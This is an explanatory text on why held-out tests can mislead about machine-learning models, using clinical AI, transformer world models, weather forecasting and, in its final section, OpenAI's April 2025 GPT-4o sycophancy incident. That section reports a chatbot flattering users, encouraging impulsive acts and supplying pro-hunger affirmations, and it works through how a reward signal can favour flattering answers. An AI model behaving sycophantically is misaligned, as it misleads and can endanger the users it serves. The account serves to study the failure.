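Developers usually check a trained model with a held-out test. They train the model on some of the examples, then compare its answers on the rest with the correct answers. A good result shows that the model has learned something general and has not just memorised its training examples.

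As with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs, how far the result carries over depends on the mix of inputs the model will meet in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a trained model as a sum over every possible input x:

probability of a wrong answer = Σ w(x) × p(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and p(x) is how often x occurs. Training settles w, while the clinic determines p. A held-out test estimates the sum using the frequencies in the developers' own collection.

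Suppose a hypothetical model misjudges 2 percent of sharp photographs and 30 percent of blurred ones. If 5 percent of the held-out test photographs are blurred, its error rate on the test is 3.4 percent. In a clinic where 40 percent are blurred, its error rate rises to 13.2 percent.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Dario and colleagues separate covariate shift, in which the form of the data changes, for instance because of new lighting or a different camera, from semantic shift, in which the content is new, such as a type of object absent from the training data. Developers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by reweighting their test results, as long as the test included enough examples of the changed form, such as blurred photographs, to measure the error on them. They can't do this for a disease that nobody had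 when they collected the data, because they have no test results for it.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness. Google developed a model that grades photographs of the retina for the condition. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, using grades agreed by a panel of international specialists as the correct answers.

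All 25,326 photographs in the test were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. Using only gradable photographs makes sense when comparing a model with people, since neither can grade an unreadable picture. But it excluded unclear photographs, one of the conditions that later caused trouble.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics in Thailand. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and Google worked with the health ministry, according to the company's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Nurses could not always darken the room, so some photographs were too poor for the system to grade. Slow internet connections delayed other results.

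Refusing to grade a poor photograph is a safer fallback than guessing, because a wrong all-clear could lead to a patient losing her sight. But a patient whose photograph is refused may have to travel to a specialist whether or not she has the disease. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model refuses one photograph in ten and grades 95 percent of the rest correctly. Out of 1,000 patients, 855 get a right answer, 45 get a wrong one and 100 get none. A test restricted to gradable photographs would show the 95 percent accuracy but leave out the 100 patients who got no answer.

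The nurses knew what their rooms and internet connections were like, but, as with the moon's radar echo at Thule, this knowledge had not been connected to the model until Beede and colleagues visited the clinics. They also found weaknesses in the older arrangement, in which nurses of varying skill first assessed each photograph before an ophthalmologist reviewed it.

A larger study suggests that the model itself performed reasonably well in clinic conditions. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4 percent of these cases, while the specialists who checked its results found 84.8 percent. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 percent, but this total combines people with disease, people with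 poor eyesight and people whose photographs could not be graded.

Those specialists reviewed every photograph as a safety measure, so the study does not show how the system would perform without them. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, accepts that the system was robust but treats its effect on patients' care as an open question, including whether people who get an immediate result are more likely to keep their specialist appointment. The difficulties in the eleven clinics therefore came less from recognising disease than from obtaining usable photographs and returning results in time, which a held-out test does not measure.

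### An alarm for sepsis

The predictions from Epic's sepsis model were themselves poor. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

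*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Its measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

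Hospital Pharmacy Europe was wrong to present the model's AUC of 0.63 as the share of cases it found, because that share also depends on the score at which a hospital sets the alert. The same article reports a more practical measure: staff following the alerts would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

Part of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the researchers used clinical signs. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but calls that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. This is a specification failure, because a model can meet its training goal by predicting billing codes well without helping a nurse decide whom to check.

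The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. In old records, these orders are a strong sign that a patient has sepsis, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the alert comes too late to be much use.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that its AUC in earlier external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments in Texas and found its alerts little better than random ones.

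COVID-19 may have added a distribution shift. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have made the model less accurate. It also suggests that the alerts may have been accurate but too many for a stretched staff to answer, since over a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. In that case, the problem would be more like the backlog of requests to Waymo's assistants than a fault in the model.

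### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and each hospital system can train it further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients.

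To compare the sites, the researchers worked out what score each would need as its alert threshold to catch 60 percent of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
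| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Copying another hospital's alert threshold could be a serious mistake. At Michigan, an alert set to Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60 percent of cases.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, so if the excluded patients count as missed, it caught only 42 percent of all cases.

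Some of the differences in AUC may come from the patients rather than the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of those patients are plainly not septic, so the model can easily score them lower than septic patients. MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC of the four systems, also had many short visits. Its median visit lasted about five hours, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan.

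How researchers count alerts makes a similar difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged each hospitalisation as a whole, but 0.62 when it judged every score separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse deciding whether to respond to a particular alert needs the second figure, because the first shows only whether the model can pick out the right patients at some point during their stay.

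The new version is clearly better, but many hospitals have not adopted it. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Equal scores, different models

Distribution shift does not explain every failure of this kind. Two models with the same design, training data and test score can still behave differently in a clinic. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on the held-out test.

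For example, suppose that diabetes produces red spots and yellow deposits in the retina, and that every diseased eye in the collection has both while every healthy eye has neither. Predictor R looks only for red spots, and predictor Y only for yellow deposits. Both classify every held-out photograph correctly.

| Photograph | Red visible | Yellow visible | Truth | Predictor R | Predictor Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
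| Diseased eye, as in training | Yes | Yes | Diseased | Diseased | Diseased |
| Healthy eye, as in training | No | No | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Diseased eye, new camera that records yellow poorly | Yes | No | Diseased | Diseased | Healthy |
| Healthy eye, reddish dirt on the lens | Yes | No | Healthy | Diseased | Healthy |

Nothing in the training data or the test favours R over Y. In a real neural network, the choice may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Developers usually treat the seed as unimportant.

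D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models on the same photographs of retinas to grade diabetic retinopathy. The models differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, when a network already trained on other pictures learns to grade retinas. The ten did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their scores differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Some of the models that did well on the ordinary test did poorly on these photographs.

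The test with the unfamiliar camera used only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. Scores from the smaller set are about 3.6 times as uncertain (the square root of 3,712/287), so chance would account for some of the extra spread. In another experiment, which did not depend on comparing scores from so small a set, the researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, then altered details such as the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests. The alterations changed some of the models' warnings, and the patients affected were largely different between two models that differed only in their random seed.

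### Telling the two problems apart

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data. Underspecification is a property of the training process, and it may do no harm until the data shift. For example, R and Y would keep giving the same results if every clinic used the old camera and kept its lenses clean.

A shift can also cause failures without any underspecification. If a pattern is strongly predictive in the training data but misleading in use, every model trained on those data will learn it and fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch. Using antibiotic orders to predict sepsis may be an example, because the orders are such a strong clue in old records that a model retrained with another random seed would probably still use them.

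Developers can tell these cases apart by training the model several times with different random seeds and testing every version under the new condition. If all the versions get worse by about the same amount, the training data are causing the problem. If only some get worse, the training process did not determine how well a model would handle the new condition, and the developers can at least keep a version that works.

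More data of the same kind will not solve either problem. A million more photographs from the old camera would still show both signs in every diseased eye, so R and Y would still tie. The photographs would also contain no information about the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues found that image models trained on much larger collections still varied from seed to seed under unfamiliar conditions.

They illustrate the point with an epidemic. Suppose that each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

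I(t) = I(0) × e^((β − 1/D)t).

Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only the difference β − 1/D. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2, so cases double about every three and a half days with both. But if nobody changes their behaviour, the standard equations predict that the first epidemic will eventually infect about 94 percent of the population and the second about 51 percent. More precise early counts would improve the estimate of 0.2 without helping to choose between these forecasts. A few observations of how long patients stay infectious would be enough to tell which one applies.

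### Testing where the model will work

D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model under conditions that matter for its intended use. In the invented example, a test on photographs from the new camera would show that Y misses diseased eyes, and a test on photographs taken through dirty lenses would show that R raises false alarms. Developers who ran only the first test would choose R without knowing that dirty lenses cause it to raise false alarms. Stress tests can therefore reveal differences between models that an ordinary test cannot, but only under conditions that someone has thought to include.

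Testing a model in the hospital that will use it requires less foresight, because the test takes place under that hospital's actual conditions. Mass General Brigham did this before deciding whether to adopt the second version of Epic's model. From March to August 2024, the model scored every patient, but nobody treating them could see the scores. Running the Thule radar for a month with the alarm disconnected would have been a similar test. At one possible threshold, the model would have caught 82 percent of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case.

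A silent trial also prevents alerts from influencing which patients are counted as having sepsis, because staff don't see them. The standard definition of sepsis used in these studies depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, which makes the model appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this could have inflated their results, because staff at all four health systems were already seeing the alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring.

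In the Massachusetts trial, Dutta and colleagues measured the model against three official definitions of sepsis, and its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Testing can't determine which definition describes the patients the hospital wants to catch, so the hospital has to decide. The model learned to recognise sepsis from examples instead of written rules, but people still had to choose the labels for those examples.

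A local test goes out of date when the patients or equipment change, so hospitals also need to keep measuring after they adopt a model. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their trial and found no decline. That is encouraging, but the trial lasted less than six months and included no upheaval like COVID-19, so it was a mild test. Weekly figures also arrive late, because somebody has to establish which patients had sepsis. Runtime checks on the inputs can warn earlier, but Dario and colleagues note that a model can fail on data that closely resemble its training data and succeed on data that do not. Clinical staff can also notice a change, as the nurses at Michigan did in 2020.

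Training on broader data can prevent some failures if the added data covers clinic conditions missing from the original. Adding photographs taken in undarkened rooms could help an eye model more than adding far more photographs taken in dark ones. The second version of Epic's model is instead trained on each hospital's own past patients, whose data is narrower but more relevant. It is unclear how much this helped, because Epic changed the algorithm at the same time and all four health systems in the 2026 study had trained the model locally, so there was no version without local training for comparison.

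## The simplified models that neural networks learn

Uber's engineers chose in advance which types of object their software could recognise. A neural network trained on examples also acts on a simplified model of the world, but it can build that model from whatever patterns help it give the right answers. The model is spread over millions of numbers that no person wrote and that are hard to interpret.

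Nobody has a complete description of sepsis, so a hospital cannot compare the model inside a sepsis alarm with the correct one. Researchers have therefore studied neural networks on subjects where they know the correct model, such as the streets of Manhattan, the rules of a board game and the law of gravity.

### Taxi routes without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote out routes between them as lists of compass directions, such as "north, north-west, east". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next direction from the start, the destination and the directions so far. Route planners normally search a street map, but the researchers did not give the networks a map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections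 and 9,846 streets.

One network learned from shortest routes, and another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third learned from random wandering. When asked for routes between new pairs of intersections, the networks gave valid answers 96 to 99 percent of the time, meaning that the routes followed real streets all the way to the destination. The first network's routes were the shortest possible 97 percent of the time.

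A high share of legal moves can be weak evidence that a neural network has learned a good model of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

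They therefore added a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible after both. The researchers sampled onward routes that a network rated as likely after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The network trained on shortest routes passed for about 10 percent of the intersections and destinations sampled, and the one trained on random wandering passed for about 50 percent.

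To see what map the answers implied, the researchers collected routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections. They started with the intersections in their true places and no streets, then used an algorithm to add streets one at a time. When a route followed a real street, the algorithm drew that street. When no street ran in the route's direction, it drew a false one to a nearby intersection, choosing the one from which the rest of the route could continue furthest. The resulting maps contained streets that passed over other streets, and streets labelled north-west that would have to start out heading east.

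The pictured map came from the network trained on random wandering. In this exercise, about a fifth of that network's routes were invalid. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to the same share of correct routes and ran the algorithm again. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's invalid routes were not just occasional errors in using a correct map.

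They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid when the replacement turns were random.

| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

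The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1 percent chance of being replaced, only about 32 percent of routes will contain a replacement. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, from 99 to 69 percent. By this rough estimate, a single forced turn, such as a closed road would require, was usually enough to make a route invalid.

### A good map and a lost driver

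The network trained on random wandering handled detours well, which is hard to explain if its map was nonsense. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. From that activity, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also used a simple formula to predict from it which intersection a legal move would lead to, and were right 89 percent of the time.

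The network might contain information about the taxi's position without using it. To test this, researchers edited the internal pattern for the taxi's position so that it matched a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It did so in only 8 percent of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

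Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets to the network losing track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the pattern for the true position is weak, a similar one can become stronger, and the network gives a direction that would be legal at that other intersection. A tourist with a perfect map makes the same kind of error when she is wrong about where she is. The comparison with randomly corrupted routes could not detect this because the network's errors were not random.

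These errors were most common on long rides that were still far from their destination. Situations where the taxi had already taken at least 60 moves and had at least 20 left made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test. When the researchers continually strengthened the pattern for the correct position, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent. The same treatment raised success in a severe detour test only from 63 to 72 percent. The model's losing track of the taxi's position therefore explains most of the illegal moves on ordinary rides but less of the trouble with detours.

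The two networks trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 percent of the intersections in one and 17 percent in the other with the same accuracy. Vafa and colleagues had found the current intersection in more than 90 percent of examples for both networks, but their measure was easier because it averaged over all examples instead of requiring high accuracy at each intersection.

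The choice of training routes mattered far more than network size or an added training goal. Networks trained on shortest routes almost never passed the severe detour tests, while a smaller network trained on random wandering passed 78 percent of them and a larger one passed 63 percent. Adding a second training goal, predicting the network's own next internal state, raised the success rate to 79 percent and produced the best record of the streets.

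### What expert games leave out

Board games show the same effect of training data. Before the taxi experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and the researchers could work out the position of the discs from the networks' internal activity. This was good evidence that a network can form a model of a board it has never seen.

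Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to two of these networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. They tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after two openings that reach the same board. The championship network scored 0 percent and the other 98 percent. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of moves with random legal ones, the championship network finished 66 percent of its games without an illegal move. The other finished at least 96 percent no matter how many moves they replaced.

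Records of skilled behaviour contain few of the situations that follow a mistake or a surprise, because championship players avoid bad moves and drivers on the shortest route do not wander. A network that learns only from such records may therefore have a poor model of the situations it faces after something goes wrong.

A later experiment suggests that a network trained to predict Othello moves may learn enough to identify the legal moves without learning the full board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello networks to output the position of every disc. The resulting boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The original training had rewarded only the prediction of moves, and two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for that purpose. The differences between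 them matter for other questions, such as which player has more discs.

### Planets without gravity

The main experiment in that paper repeats a piece of scientific history. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers falling objects and much else. It gives the force between two bodies as

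F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions one step ahead accurately, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet had stayed where it was.

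They then gave the network a new task, predicting the force on a planet, with a few correct answers to learn from. Any limited set of examples fits many rules, so the rule a network arrives at depends partly on what it has already learned. If its predictions of orbits had relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the other forces.

For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the positions. The network's answers for the other positions were poor. In a larger test with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Across five samples of the network's answers, it found five different laws, all wrong. One was

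F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which makes the force depend on the planet's mass but not on its distance from the star. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced answers from which the same program recovered Newton's law every time. The examples therefore contained enough information, and the formula search worked.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three chatbots from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text includes a great deal about gravity. The researchers gave them a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of those moments, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the chatbots' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. A chatbot can have Newton's law in its training data and still fail to apply it to a question that doesn't mention it.

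### Did the test erase what it measured?

Further training changes a network, so a poor result afterwards may not show what the network contained before. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and compared two methods. The first retrained the whole network to predict forces, and the second left it unchanged and fitted a weighted sum to its internal numbers. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

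The correlation between the estimated and true forces was 0.91 for the unchanged network and 0.05 for the retrained one. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the unchanged network had done much of the calculation itself. Retraining had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the retraining examples, which all had a star of the same mass. Their explanation fits the solar system test, which had only one star, better than the larger test by Vafa and colleagues, in which the stars' masses varied.

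Even without retraining, the force estimates were off by about a quarter on average, and the formula recovered from them combined Newton's inverse-square term with an unexplained remainder. The network contained an approximation of the force, but this experiment does not show that it used the approximation to predict orbits. Beckmann and colleagues had stronger evidence for their taxi map because when they changed the internal position, the next turn also changed.

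The result of the original test still matters to anyone who plans to adapt a network by retraining it, as developers commonly do. If retraining destroys useful knowledge, the adapted network will perform badly even though the original had the knowledge it needed. Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more than it originally had. In simulations of an exploding star, where the original network had learned little, Internò and colleagues got a correlation of 0.71 after retraining it and at best 0.21 without retraining.

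### Two models that both predict orbits

Networks with different designs can learn different models from the same orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

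Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added small random errors during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With only two, r₀ and r₁, separated by a short time Δt, the standard approximation for the next position is

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at r₁. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion in a straight line and come directly from the input. What remains to be worked out is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

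With 100 earlier positions, the network can instead find the ellipse that best fits them all and continue along it, as Kepler did. The researchers tested which quantities could be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers by measuring how much of each quantity's variation the sum explained.

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
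| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% | Higher |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% | Lower |

The network with the longer memory predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A developer comparing the two networks' scores on a held-out test would therefore choose the one that fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and that would be sensible for a single planet orbiting a single star.

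If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a network that continued the old curve would mispredict its path. A network that calculated forces would have a better starting point, although it would still need to account for the second star. Liu and colleagues expect networks with Newton-like models to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

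### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting is a practical test of how neural networks handle unfamiliar conditions. Traditional forecasts use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which apply to a record storm as much as to an ordinary one. AI forecasting systems learn from records of past weather. A program that forecast by averaging the most similar past storms could never predict one stronger than the strongest in its records. Neural networks have no such built-in limit, so researchers have to find out how far beyond its data a network can predict.

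In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model without the strongest storms and found that it underestimated them in its forecasts. The model did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean basin. It had apparently learned something about strong storms that applied in more than one basin, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

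Other comparisons had similar results. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in a paper first released in 2025 that physics-based systems outperformed AI ones on record-breaking extremes. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI system from China, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based systems, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

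More recent results favour AI. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of extreme heat over land and found that AI systems that give probabilities clearly beat the leading European physics-based system, including on record-breaking events, in every region and at every forecast length they considered. They argue that several earlier studies were unfair to AI because they judged it on single forecasts.

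Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that tomorrow's high will be 38 degrees and a 20 percent chance that it will be 43, and the local record is 41. A network trained to minimize its average squared error should forecast the mean, 39 degrees. If the temperature reaches 43, the network will appear to have missed the record completely. A system that gives probabilities can report a 20 percent chance of a record with the same model of the weather.

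*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three such systems on 178 tropical cyclones and also found improvements in several respects. Two of the systems, versions prepared for everyday forecasting, had a larger relative advantage over the European system near cyclones than across the globe. However, the storm intensities they forecast stayed close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, even after further training on different data. If ERA5 understates storm intensity, the forecasts are likely to understate it too.

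These successes do not directly contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues. A heat record is usually a record for one place, and a temperature that would be unprecedented in London is ordinary in Phoenix. A network trained on data from both cities may be able to apply what it learned in one to the other, much as the storm network did between ocean basins. Sun and colleagues tested the harder case in which the data contain no example of such an event anywhere.

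### What accurate prediction shows

Accurate prediction shows that a network has learned something about its subject. The taxi network trained on random wandering could not have navigated Manhattan by guessing, and it did turn out to contain a good map. But accuracy alone doesn't identify the model that produced the predictions. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces, for example, give nearly the same predictions for an undisturbed planet. The taxi networks had the same underspecification problem, since the one trained on shortest routes scored as well as the one trained on random wandering until a test forced it to make a wrong turn.

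Poor answers can also have more than one explanation. The random-wandering network produced an impossible map because it lost track of its position, and the orbit network lost some of its knowledge when researchers retrained it. Looking inside a network can distinguish these explanations, but the researchers who did so already knew what to look for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests also require someone to specify the correct model in advance.

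The storm experiment suggests a test that developers can run without knowing the correct model. They can remove one kind of rare event from the training data, retrain the network and see how it handles that event. A driverless car company could leave out floods, or a hospital could leave out patients from an epidemic. The result would give the developers some idea of how their system behaves under unlisted conditions, though it would not show which of those conditions are still to come.

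## A chatbot trained on the wrong measure of success: GPT-4o in April 2025

A neural network learns whatever helps it score well in training, so its developers have to choose a score that rewards the right thing. That was easy for the Othello networks, because the record of each game shows which move came next. Developers have no such record of whether a chatbot's advice about a marriage or a business plan was good, so they use substitutes, including ratings from users.

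In April 2025 OpenAI added one of these substitutes to the training of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to praise users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

### The update and its withdrawal

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, explained what had happened, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail three days later. According to the second account, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Among other things,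 the signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

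OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version, known internally as HH. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch.

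Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, while the newspaper relied partly on employees' recollections. In both accounts, experienced people noticed a problem before the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results than to their judgment.

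The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the meantime, someone pretending to have an eating disorder had asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

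### When the score and the goal diverge

A training score is a specification, and a flattering answer can meet it just as 1 × 14 met the specification in Smith's factoring example. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give either a frank answer or a flattering one. Invented ratings out of 10 for each answer's helpfulness and approval show how adding a signal could change which answer scores higher.

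| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 6 |
| Flattering | 5 | 8 |

Let w be the weight that training gives to approval, so that

score = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × approval.

The frank answer then scores 8 − 2w and the flattering one 5 + 3w. The scores are equal when w is 0.6. Training favours the frank answer when w is lower than that and the flattering one when it is higher.

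Suppose that w starts at 0.45 and an update makes three changes that each raise it by 0.06. The frank answer still scores higher with any one change (6.98 to 6.53) or any two (6.86 to 6.71), so engineers who tested the changes separately or in pairs would find nothing wrong. With all three, w is 0.63 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.89 to 6.74.

Training can magnify even that small lead of 0.15. As a simple stand-in for training, suppose the model writes n answers and we keep the one with the highest score. If one answer in ten is flattering, the chance of keeping a flattering one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, because flattering answers always outscore the rest.

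| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is flattering | Average approval | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 41% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 88% | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 99% | 8.0 | 5.0 |

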